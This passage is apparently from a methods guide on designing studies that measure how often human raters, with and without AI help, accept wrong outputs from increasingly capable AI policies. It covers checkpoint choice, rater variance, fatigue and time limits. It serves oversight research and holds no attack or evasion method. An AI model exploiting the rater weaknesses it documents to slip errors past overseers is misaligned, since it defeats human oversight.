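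An experimenter could draw a policy's wrong outputs from several neighboring checkpoints instead of one, which would average out some of the scatter without any extra human judgments. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models on a science test moved within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints, and that averaging over neighboring checkpoints made predictions about larger models more reliable. Averaging does not remove differences between training runs. But the benchmarks on which scores varied most between checkpoints were mostly also the ones on which scores varied between random seeds, so comparing checkpoints from one run at least shows which tasks to avoid.

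### When more tasks do not make a leaderboard more reliable

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same kind of limit in leaderboards for AI agents. An agent combines a model with a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and turns its text into actions. They examined how reliably agents' results rank the underlying models, mainly using 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds.

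Reliability here runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in measured performance that comes from lasting differences between models. With t tasks and s scaffolds, it is

M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models, T is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, S is the variance from some models doing better in particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks t grows, the terms with t shrink toward zero, but S/s does not change. Reliability therefore cannot exceed M / (M + S/s), however many tasks the benchmark has.

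On most of the benchmarks, reliability was already within 0.10 of that ceiling, the value it would reach with infinitely many similar tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Only two of the nine benchmarks could have passed 0.75 through extra tasks alone. Extra tasks do help when a model's score depends heavily on which tasks it gets.

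Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold from the same data had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, because the scaffold's influence is then part of what is being measured. For the models themselves, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. An oversight study can similarly measure five policies' rates almost perfectly and still provide very little information about the trend.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using just one, would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A balanced selection of tasks would be as reliable as the full set and would cost about $19,000 to run, compared with more than $47,000. Ranking models is a different problem from fitting a slope, but in both cases extra measurements reduce only the sources of error that they average over. If the policies in an oversight study are agents, how well each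 model suits its scaffold also contributes to the scatter among checkpoints, and running each policy in several scaffolds would average out some of that variation.

### Wide range or even spacing?

The variance of the slope estimate is inversely proportional to the sum of the policies' squared distances from the average capability, so a wide range of capabilities makes the estimate much more precise. If the policies cover only half of the intended range, a 25-point rise shrinks to 12.5 points, while the error in measuring it stays the same.

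If the trend is certain to be a straight line, the best design puts all the checkpoints at the two ends. Ten checkpoints with 100 judgments each, half at capability 0 and half at 1, give a half-width of 10 points instead of 16. But such a design can't show what happens in between. Compare two possible trends in assisted false acceptance:

| Capability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
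| Steady rise | 10% | 16% | 22.5% | 29% | 35% | 25 points |
| Rise, then plateau | 10% | 22.5% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 25 points |

The fitted slopes are the same, but in the second case false acceptance stopped rising halfway up the scale, which suggests a quite different result for the next generation of models. Five checkpoints would be unlikely to reveal this plateau, because its rates lie at most 7.5 points from the fitted line, and scatter and sampling error together move each rate by about 6 points in the running example.

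A compromise is to put four checkpoints at each end and two in the middle. The half-width is then 12 points, and if the trend plateaus as in the table, the middle pair would be 2.2 standard errors above the line between the ends. That is borderline evidence of a bend, so a researcher who cares about the shape of the trend needs more checkpoints in the middle or more altogether.

Uneven spacing can make the slope depend almost entirely on one policy. Suppose a study has four weak policies at capabilities 0 to 0.15 and one strong policy at 1. The formula gives this design a slightly smaller slope variance than five evenly spaced checkpoints, but the study is in effect comparing one strong policy with a group of weak ones. If the strong policy happens to be 10 points more misleading than others of its strength, the slope is too high by nearly 11 points.

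### One training run or many model families?

Saved stages of one training run share their architecture, data and method, which makes them easier to compare, but they are not independent. A habit that appears early, such as writing long and confident explanations, may last for the rest of training and shift all later rates in the same direction.

Suppose the run drifts randomly away from the general trend and is typically 5 points off by the end. With 20 saved stages and unlimited judgments, the ordinary formula would give the slope a standard error of about 1 point. The true standard error is more than 5 points, and saving 200 stages would not reduce it. The points lie close to a line because each stage's deviation carries over to the next.

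Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, measured an effect of this kind in the incomes of 381 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019. A city that is richer than its population would predict tends to stay that way for decades. Treating the yearly deviations as independent made the estimated relationship between population and income look six times as precise as it was. Measuring the relationship from a single city would require centuries or millennia of data.

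Separate model families avoid this problem but introduce others. Developers of stronger models often use newer data and more training on human feedback, and they may teach their models a more persuasive style. False acceptance could then rise across families even if making a model stronger within any one family had no effect. Kirkley's data on cities show a similar gap between trends across cities and within them. Across cities, income is proportional to population raised to the power 1.07, so larger cities are richer per person. Within a growing city, the power is only 1.01, which is consistent with no gain per person. One likely reason is that productive workers move to large cities. Cochrane warns that a trend across studies can even be the reverse of the trend within each study.

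Having thousands of models doesn't solve this. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used data from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, but many were modified versions of a few base models. Counting related models as independent exaggerates precision. The slope of benchmark score against model size also varied a lot across benchmarks, developers and architectures, with a variance almost as large as the square of the average slope. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about one in seven would be negative, even though scores rise with size on average.

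The better design includes weaker and stronger policies from each of several families, so that the experimenter can compare policies within a family. Suppose five families each supply one policy at capability 0 and one at 1, with 100 judgments of each policy. Any effect shared by both of a family's policies cancels in the comparison. The five differences leave four degrees of freedom, and the half-width is about 12 points if the families share the same slope. Few families span the whole scale, though. If each covers only half of it, the half-width for the full scale doubles to about 25 points. If the slopes differ between families, the number of families limits precision, and adding stages or sizes within each family helps little.

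### Errors in the capability scale

The formula also assumes that the experimenter knows each policy's capability exactly. In practice, capability is itself an estimate, usually from benchmark scores. Random errors on the horizontal axis flatten the fitted line, because some policies appear stronger or weaker than they are. With many checkpoints spread evenly from 0 to 1, the slope shrinks by the factor

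(1/12) / (1/12 + error variance)

where 1/12 is the variance of the true capabilities. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 turn a true rise of 25 points into an apparent rise of 22, and errors of 0.2 reduce it to 17. Neither more judgments nor more checkpoints correct this. A study with a poor capability scale may therefore conclude that assistance keeps pace with deception when it does not.

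Measuring capability takes no raters, so this remedy is much easier than collecting human judgments. The experimenter can test each policy on many questions from several benchmarks, separate from the questions the raters see. Combining benchmarks appears to help. On the leaderboard of 4,000 models, a general ability factor inferred from six benchmarks rose with model size far more consistently than the raw scores did.

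The scale used to measure model strength can also change the shape of the trend. If the benchmark is nearly saturated, the strongest policies all score close to 100%, so a steady rise in false acceptance looks like a sudden jump. The jump might disappear on another scale that ranks the policies the same way. An experimenter should choose the scale before collecting judgments and check whether false acceptance still rises on a second scale.

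## How much do raters differ, and what does it cost?

We calculated the sample sizes so far as if every judgment were independent and came from a different person. In a real study, each rater judges dozens of outputs, and raters differ in *leniency* (how readily they accept outputs, right or wrong), *skill* (how well they tell right from wrong), and *responsiveness* (how much their verdicts change when the policy gets stronger or when they get AI help).

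In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that the effect of AI assistance varied among them. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict the effect, so an experimenter can't count on getting raters who respond alike by choosing people with similar backgrounds.

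### Separating leniency from skill

A rater's false acceptance rate depends on both leniency and skill. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two by also using the rater's judgments of correct outputs. Under its assumptions, every output arouses some suspicion in the rater, wrong outputs arouse more on average, and the rater rejects an output when suspicion passes a personal threshold. Skill is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for correct ones, and leniency is the height of the threshold.

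*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a rater rejects (100% minus the false acceptance rate), and R the rater's false rejection rate. Then

skill: d′ = z(H) − z(R)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(R)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. A rater who guesses has a d′ of zero, and a higher c means a more lenient rater. Take three invented raters:

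| | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Skill d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Rater B | 26% | 26% | 1.29 | 0 |
| Rater C | 50% | 26% | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Raters A and B are equally skilled and differ only in that A is more lenient, while C has half their skill. Comparing only their false acceptance rates would make B look best and A and C look equally bad.

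The same formulas apply to both arms. In an earlier example, help cut false acceptance from 50% to 35% but raised false rejection from 10% to 25%. The help made raters stricter and also slightly worse at telling right from wrong, with d′ falling from 1.28 to 1.06. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that AI support can shift people's thresholds in this way while their overall performance looks the same. When the AI helped people weigh hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, their thresholds stayed close to those of people without AI.

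Leniency can make a rater more accurate. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general tendency to accept an AI's advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when it is less accurate. The best threshold for rejecting an output depends on how often the policy is wrong. A rater makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting an output only when its level of suspiciousness is at least *k* times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones, where *k* is the number of correct outputs per wrong output. For example, *k* is 1 if the policy is wrong half the time and 9 if it is wrong 10% of the time.

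For raters as skilled as A and B, the best false acceptance rate is then 26% with the first policy and 86% with the second. False acceptance could therefore rise by 60 points because raters sensibly adjusted to a more accurate policy, even if they were just as skilled and the errors were no more convincing. If missing an error is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the best rate for the second policy falls back to 26%. To measure how misleading the errors are, experimenters should show raters the same share of wrong outputs at every checkpoint and tell them what that share is.

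Skill estimates for a single rater are rough. Someone who judges five wrong outputs and rejects them all has an H of 100%, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of outputs, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Estimating skill from many raters together is better.

### What a rater's fiftieth judgment is worth

A lenient rater is lenient about the next output too, so fifty judgments by one person say less about raters in general than fifty judgments by fifty people. Let m be the number of judgments per rater and ρ the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. The sampling variance is then larger than for independent judgments by a factor called the *design effect*:

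1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.05. If the false acceptance rate is near 50%, individual raters' rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so it would be normal for one rater to accept 39% of wrong outputs and another 61%. If 20 raters make 50 judgments each, the design effect is 3.45, and the 1,000 judgments are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. If 100 raters make 10 each, the design effect is 1.45, and the 1,000 judgments are equivalent to about 690.

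Twenty raters can provide at most as much information as 20/0.05 = 400 independent judgments, however many judgments they make. Telling a 40% rate from a 50% rate took 385 independent judgments per arm. Reaching that takes about 9,750 judgments per arm with 20 different raters in each arm, but about 450 with 100 raters in each.

Analysts who ignore differences between raters can find differences between systems that don't exist. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 people rate machine-written summaries, then used the ratings to simulate studies comparing equally good systems. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgments per summary. When the same three simulated raters judged every summary, standard tests found a significant difference in about 40% of the studies, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 raters, the error rate was still about 3 percentage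 points too high.

### Which differences cancel?

The design effect above applies when each rater contributes to only one of the conditions under comparison. Suppose instead that every rater judges outputs from every checkpoint, both with and without help. A rater who accepts 10 points more than average everywhere then raises all the rates by the same amount, and the differences between them do not change. What remains is responsiveness:

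| How raters differ | Trend in F1 | Benefit of help at one checkpoint | Growth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency or skill that shifts every rate equally | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Response to stronger policies, the same in both arms | Remains | Cancels | Cancels |
| Response to help, the same at every checkpoint | Cancels | Remains | Cancels |
| Response to help that changes with policy strength | Remains | Remains | Remains |

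If raters' leniency has a standard deviation of 11 points, and 10 raters judge one checkpoint while 10 others judge a second, leniency contributes 5 points to the standard error of the difference. If all 20 raters judge both checkpoints, it contributes nothing. But if the rise in false acceptance also varies between raters, with a standard deviation of 15 points, that variation contributes 15/√20, or 3.4 points, however many outputs each rater judges. Differences in skill cancel only if they matter equally at every checkpoint. If skill matters most for the subtle errors of strong policies, more and less skilled raters will differ in how much their false acceptance rises.

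This design helps more when raters differ in their general level than when they differ in how they respond to the condition. In the worked example of *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial for psychologists, general differences between participants account for 29% of the variance, and differences in their response to the experimental condition account for less than 0.1%, so having everyone take part in every condition would remove nearly all the participant variance.

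In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) recommend this arrangement whenever feasible, but note that earlier conditions can affect later ones. A rater who has seen an assistant flag invented citations may start looking for them unaided, which lowers F0 and makes the assistant's help look less useful. One compromise is to keep each rater in one arm but show them every checkpoint. Rater leniency then cancels out of the trend in F1, which determines whether there is divergence, but not out of the benefit.

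Evidence from machine translation supports giving each rater outputs from every system. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from 13 professional translators, used them to simulate repeated studies, and measured how often a second study agreed with the direction of every significant difference in the first. For English to German, such agreement was about twice as likely when one person rated all systems' translations of the same document as when translations were assigned freely. Giving each rater the same number of translations from each system, but of different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less.

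An oversight study should probably settle for the second method and give each rater the same number of outputs from every checkpoint, on different questions. A rater who has looked up when the Suez Canal opened to check one policy's answer already knows whether the next policy's answer to the same question is right.

### Why more raters cannot make up for too few outputs

Outputs differ as well. Some wrong answers mislead almost everyone and others almost no one, so a hundred people judging the same ten errors provide a good measurement of those ten errors and a poor one of the policy. Assume that rates are near 50%, that 5% of the variance comes from differences between raters and 20% from differences between outputs, and that the rest is specific to single judgments. The variance of a measured rate, in squared percentage points, is then

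2,500 × (0.05/raters + 0.20/outputs + 0.75/judgments)

For 1,000 judgments, this gives:

| Design | Different wrong outputs | Standard error | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 raters judge the same 10 outputs | 10 | 7.3 points | 47 |
| 20 raters judge the same 50 outputs | 50 | 4.3 | 138 |
| 20 raters judge 50 different outputs each | 1,000 | 2.9 | 290 |
| 100 raters judge 10 different outputs each | 1,000 | 1.9 | 690 |

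Increasing only the number of raters shrinks the first and last terms of the formula but not the middle one. Increasing only the number of outputs does not shrink the first term. Judd and colleagues show that statistical power therefore levels off below 100% if either number stays fixed. In one of their examples, participants respond to eight items, half in each condition, and the items account for 30% of the variance. By their formula, the power to detect a medium-sized effect cannot exceed about 20%, however many participants there are. With 32 items that account for 10% of the variance, the maximum is about 99%.

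They also show that if each person gives a fixed number of responses, giving everyone different items always yields more statistical power. With thirty people judging 15 items each, that would take 450 items, which may be too many. Splitting the people into three groups of ten, each with a different set of 15 items, reduces the total to 45, compared with 15 if everyone judged the same set.

For strong policies, wrong outputs are often scarcer than raters. One pass through the 74 physics questions mentioned earlier produced about four wrong answers. With only four, the differences between those answers would keep the standard error above 11 points even if thousands of people judged them.

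### Three raters and a hundred items

Around 2019, most human evaluations of AI-written text used few items and very few raters. Card and colleagues surveyed such evaluations at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing. Of the experiments with numerical rating scales, 69% used 100 items or fewer, 57% collected three ratings per item, and 28% did not report how many raters took part. Of all the human evaluations in the survey, including those without numerical scales, only 24% reported any significance test.

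Card and colleagues estimated how much raters vary in six larger datasets, with all ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of raters' general leniency ranged from 0 to 0.11 across datasets. The standard deviation of their responsiveness, meaning here how much a rater's scores changed from one model to another, ranged from 0.02 to 0.17 across datasets and models. In three of the six datasets, raters varied more in responsiveness than in leniency for every model. Having every rater judge every model would not have removed the variation in responsiveness.

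From these estimates they built two scenarios and simulated studies:

| Standard deviation | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rater leniency | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rater responsiveness to the model | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Item difficulty | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Difference between models varying by item | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Remaining variation in single ratings | 0.16 | 0.26 |

In the high-variance scenario, which was typical of most of the datasets, a study with three raters and 100 items would usually miss a difference between models smaller than about 0.2, a fifth of the scale. Responsiveness explains most of this limit. With three raters, it contributes 0.11/√3, or 0.064, to the standard error, and 2.8 times that is 0.18. Three raters therefore could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.18, even with unlimited items. In the low-variance scenario, detecting a difference of 0.05 still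 required ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

These datasets contain opinions about text quality, so the figures are only a first guess for judgments of right and wrong. Still, a standard deviation of 11 points in responsiveness is a reasonable planning assumption for an oversight study until a pilot gives a better estimate.

### What a majority vote hides

Researchers who collect three ratings per item often combine them into one verdict by majority vote. If each rater independently accepts a wrong output with probability p, the majority accepts it with probability p² × (3 − 2p). In the running example, this changes the rates considerably:

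| | Weakest policy | Strongest policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0, single raters | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| F0, majority of three | 10% | 50% | +40 |
| F1, single raters | 10% | 35% | +25 |
| F1, majority of three | 3% | 28% | +25 |
| Benefit, single raters | 10 points | 15 points | +5 |
| Benefit, majority of three | 8 | 22 | +14 |

Taking a majority vote nearly triples the growth of the benefit, although no rater has behaved differently. It also hides how the errors are distributed. The majority accepts 50% of wrong outputs if each one misleads half the raters, and also if half of the outputs mislead everyone and the rest mislead no one. In the first case, a second reader would catch many of the errors that the first reader missed, but in the second case they would catch none.

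Experimenters cannot estimate rater variance from combined votes, so they should keep every judgment with an anonymous code for the rater. They should compute majority votes only if the oversight process under study uses them.

### More judgments per output or more outputs?

Later simulations seem to disagree about whether to spread a fixed number of ratings over more items or collect more ratings per item. Riley and colleagues found that rating each document once gave more repeatable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. With the total number of judgments fixed, Steen and Markert also found that one judgment per summary gave more statistical power than repeated judgments. But Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, concluded that as many as 100 ratings per item can be worthwhile. Pandita, Korn and colleagues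 (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended that work to categorical ratings and also favored more ratings per item.

The two studies measured different things. Riley and colleagues wanted each system's average score. Ratings that are too harsh on some documents and too generous on others cancel out in that average, so rating new documents helps more than rating the same ones again. Homan and colleagues studied subjective questions, such as how toxic a comment is, and treated the truth about each item as a distribution of opinions. One of their measures is the distance between a model's average rating and people's average rating on each item, averaged over all items. Distances are never negative, so noise in them does not cancel out, and reducing it takes more ratings of each item. When they instead counted the items on which one model came closer to human opinion than the other, adding items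 worked better.

A false acceptance rate is an average over outputs whose correctness is already known, so estimating it resembles the problem Riley and colleagues studied. The experimenter should collect one judgment per wrong output, and repeat judgments only after running out of wrong outputs. But finding out *which* errors mislead most people takes many judgments of each error.

A study can collect one judgment per output and still use many raters, for example by dividing a thousand outputs among a hundred people. Homan and colleagues did not examine how the number of raters matters, because their simulation treated ratings of different items as independent, as if no one rated two items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the same person rating several items. In a dataset of social media comments,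 where the same people had rated batches of 20, this raised the smallest budget that gave a significant difference in accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. One rating per comment was still best for that measure. In a dataset of conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, the best number was 40 ratings per conversation.

### Raters who secretly use AI

Raters in the unassisted arm may ask a chatbot for help. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (October 2026) report the first direct observations of this on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them to 712,930 submissions in more than 127,000 studies.

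ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of submissions, although 68% of these workers had used it for a study at least once. The rate had not risen detectably in over three years. 21 workers, about 5%, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Earlier estimates, based on self-reports or automatic detection, ranged from 0% to 35%.

The 1% is an average over all kinds of studies, and the rate may be higher in oversight studies. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT in studies that paid more or took longer. About half of the assisted submissions involved questions of knowledge or reasoning, and about half involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional AI detector does not check. The figures leave out other chatbots, which three quarters of these workers used more than once a month. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than Prolific workers in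 general do.

If raters secretly get help as good as the experiment's own assistant on a share s of the unassisted judgments, the measured benefit of assistance shrinks from A to (1 − s) × A. At 1%, a benefit of 15 points becomes 14.9, which hardly matters. The problem is more serious if raters turn to a chatbot more often when the outputs get harder to check. Suppose they do so for 1% of the weakest policy's outputs and 35% of the strongest policy's. The true benefit grows from 10 to 15 points, but the measured benefit falls from 9.9 to 9.8, hiding the growth. The trend in F1 is less vulnerable because those raters already have help, although a chatbot better than the official assistant would lower it too.

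Some raters use AI even when the instructions forbid it. In studies that clearly prohibited AI use, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions with a payment decision, and the researchers running those studies had approved and paid for all of them. Because a few workers are responsible for most of the use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers on their record across many studies as well as checking single responses. Limiting the number of judgments per rater also helps, since it keeps one person with a chatbot from supplying a large part of the unassisted arm. For a small study of experts, the experimenter can have raters work on supervised computers.

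## How do fatigue and time limits change the trends?

A rater may judge the hundredth output differently from the first. If this affects all policies equally, it mostly adds noise. Suppose tired raters judge a fifth of all outputs by coin toss. In the running example, a true rise in assisted false acceptance from 10% to 35% would then appear as a rise from 18% to 38%. The rise shrinks from 25 points to 20, and detecting it takes about 75 judgments per checkpoint instead of 40.

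Bias is worse than random noise, because more judgments don't remove it. If every rater sees the strongest policies last, the measured slope includes the effect of fatigue.

### What happens over a long session

Research on fading attention began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Medical image reading is closer to judging AI outputs, since the reader decides case by case whether something is wrong. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalyzed six experiments in which medical staff read between 27 and 100 cases in a session. A missed abnormality corresponds to a false acceptance, and a false alarm to a false rejection. From the start to the end of a session, the rates changed as follows:

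| Session | Missed abnormalities | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chest CT scans, limited time per case | +41 points | −3 (not significant) |
| 100 chest X-rays | +8 | −5 (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | +1 (not significant) | −27 |
| 50 mammograms | +7 (not significant) | −7 (not significant) |
| 27 mammograms | −15 | −8 |

Readers of the 27 mammograms improved on both measures, which looks like an effect of practice. The 41-point rise in the CT study is larger than the 25-point trend in the running example. But these experiments weren't designed to measure changes within a session, and most used only a few case orders, so harder cases late in the session may explain part of the change.

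Readers who set their own pace did much better. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts in England's screening program as they read the mammograms of more than a million women. The experts chose when to take breaks. As they read 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, which usually took more than two hours, the share of cancers they found did not change detectably. They sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%.

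Paid online workers also performed steadily in Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), *A Glimpse Far into the Future*. In one task, they judged whether an answer to a question about an image was correct. Among the 177 people who completed at least 100 batches of 50 such judgments, agreement with the majority was 88.1% at the start and 89.0% at the end, while the time per judgment fell by about a quarter. However, workers could stop whenever they liked, so people who tired quickly probably never reached 100 batches.

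A smaller group with a fixed workload did worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, as people do when they stop thinking about each case. But the later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and exam preparation, and the students spread them over more days, so fatigue is only one possible cause.

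Together these studies suggest that performance falls most when sessions are long and someone else sets the pace. None of them involved checking long written arguments, so an experimenter can't use them to estimate a correction for fatigue. It is safer to design the experiment so that the size of the fatigue effect hardly matters.

### Judging policies in order of strength

Suppose fresh raters accept 20% of wrong outputs from every policy, so the true slope is zero. Suppose also that fatigue steadily raises this acceptance rate by 20 percentage points over a session of 100 wrong outputs, 20 from each of five policies. That increase is about midway between the effects in the chest X-ray and CT studies.

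| Order of judging | x = 0 | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.75 | x = 1 | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest policy first | 22% | 26% | 30% | 34% | 38% | +16 points |
| Strongest policy first | 38% | 34% | 30% | 26% | 22% | −16 |
| Random order (on average) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

An experimenter could easily have raters judge checkpoints in training order by accident, for example by collecting judgments of each checkpoint as it is saved. Practice has the opposite effect to fatigue. If raters get better over the session and judge the strongest policy last, their improvement hides a real rise in false acceptance.

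Dropout can also hide the effect of fatigue on accuracy. When Hata and colleagues showed workers their own scores and required 96% accuracy, 200 of 267 workers quit after falling below that level. If the less accurate raters leave an oversight study early, only the more accurate ones remain to judge the final items.

The order of conditions can also bias the measured benefit of assistance. If all raters work unaided in the first half of the session and with assistance in the second, fatigue in this example lowers the measured benefit by 10 points.

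Random order removes most of this error. Chance still places some policies slightly later than others, which typically produces a false slope of 1.6 points for one rater. Averaging over 20 raters reduces this to 0.4 points if each rater gets a separate random order, but it stays at 1.6 if they all share one. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, one annotator called 5.6% of the items from 2026 annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day. Because the items appeared in random order, this drift affected the overall rate more than it affected comparisons between groups of items.

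*Counterbalancing* sets the orders deliberately instead of leaving them to chance. In the simplest version, half of the raters see the items in reverse order. A false slope in one group then cancels the opposite slope in the other, provided the groups tire alike. A large trial in English breast screening used this method. According to its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, two specialists normally read each batch in the same order, so any lapses in attention would fall on the same women. The trial had the second specialist read in reverse. This did not raise the number of cancers found, but it later let Taylor-Phillips and colleagues check whether the recall rate fell because of time on task or because of which women appeared late in a batch. Both readers recalled fewer women as they went on, even though they had started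 from opposite ends, so the fall came from time on task.

Reversing the order of the policies works less well when fatigue builds up slowly and then quickly. The first and last policies each get some very tired raters while the middle ones get none, so the trend can look curved even though its slope is right. An oversight study can avoid this by dividing the session into short blocks that each contain the same number of outputs from every policy, in random order. Short sessions also help, since the clear declines in detection in the medical experiments came in sessions of 100 cases. A few practice outputs at the start, excluded from the results, keep raters' early learning from affecting the trend.

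The analyst can also add a term for trial position to the regression, mainly to check how much acceptance changes over a session. After randomization, the term hardly improves precision, because fatigue of this size accounts for less than 2% of the variance of single judgments. If everyone judged the policies in order of strength, the term can't correct for fatigue, because position and capability rise together and no regression can separate their effects.

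Random order also doesn't remove fatigue that affects some policies more than others. Suppose that by the end of the session, tiredness adds 5 points to false acceptance for the weakest policy but 25 for the strongest, whose errors take more concentration to find. Averaged over the session, the slope is then 10 points steeper than it would be for fresh raters. This overstates the trend for real evaluators unless they work equally long sessions. An analyst can check for this kind of fatigue by letting the effect of position in the session vary with capability.

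### How raters learn what to expect

Raters also change because they learn how often errors occur. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumor in a scan, which is comparable to a wrong output. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons between searches with rare targets and searches in which about half the cases contained one. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, though smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change detectably.

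The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Such feedback can have lasting effects. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people judged photographs of skin lesions in blocks of 80, in which either 20% or 50% showed a melanoma. After a 20% block with feedback, people were more reluctant to report melanoma in the next block, whatever share of its photographs showed one. After a 50% block with feedback, they reported it more readily. Neither effect faded detectably over hours or days. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one.

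Most people probably begin an oversight study expecting an AI model to be right most of the time. If half of the outputs are wrong and raters find out, they become stricter. In the earlier example, raters A and B were equally skilled, but A accepted 50% of wrong outputs and B accepted 26%, only because A was more lenient. A rater who starts the session like A and finishes like B lowers false acceptance by 24 points without getting better at spotting errors. If the strongest policies come last, this would hide almost all of a 25-point rise in false acceptance.

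Showing raters the same share of wrong outputs at every checkpoint keeps their threshold from shifting with the policies' accuracy, unless they bring different expectations from an earlier round. In Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, 12 novices first classified blood cells with feedback while abnormal cells became rare. When the feedback stopped and half the cells were abnormal again, they kept reporting too few abnormal cells for the next 120 images.

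A practice round with feedback should therefore contain the same share of wrong outputs as the main study, which is best run without feedback. Mixing the policies' outputs and hiding which policy wrote each one keeps raters from setting a separate threshold for each policy.

Judgments of correct outputs help distinguish a shifting threshold from fatigue, because a tired rater who guesses makes more mistakes on both correct and wrong outputs. The English mammography readers became more reluctant to recall women, with little sign that their skill changed. Both problems can occur together in real oversight, where errors may be very rare. UK AISI notes that people who audit a stream of almost entirely harmless AI actions may struggle to stay attentive.

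### A fixed limit gives long outputs less scrutiny

With a fixed time limit, a study measures how many errors get past a given amount of human time. That depends on the length of the output as well as on how convincing its errors are. As a simple model, suppose a rater checks r words per minute for T minutes, and the output has L words. The error is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, the rater catches it with probability q after reaching it, and the rater accepts any output in which they have found nothing wrong. The false acceptance rate is then

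1 − q × (the smaller of 1 and r × T / L)

Suppose raters check 200 words per minute and catch 80% of the errors they reach. With an AI assistant's comments they catch 95%, but reading the comments takes a minute. The weak policy writes 400 words and the strong one writes 1,200, and the errors in both are equally hard to spot.

| Time limit | Without help, weak → strong | With help, weak → strong | Benefit, weak → strong |
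|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20% → 60% | 5% → 68% | 15 → −8 points |
| 5 minutes | 20% → 33% | 5% → 37% | 15 → −3 |
| 7 minutes | 20% → 20% | 5% → 5% | 15 → 15 |
| 3 minutes per 400 words | 20% → 20% | 5% → 5% | 15 → 15 |

An experimenter who allows three minutes finds a huge divergence and concludes that help backfires with strong policies, but one who allows seven finds no divergence and help equally useful with weak and strong policies. If the assistant pointed straight to the suspicious sentence, it would save time instead of taking it up, and the three-minute limit would exaggerate its benefit.

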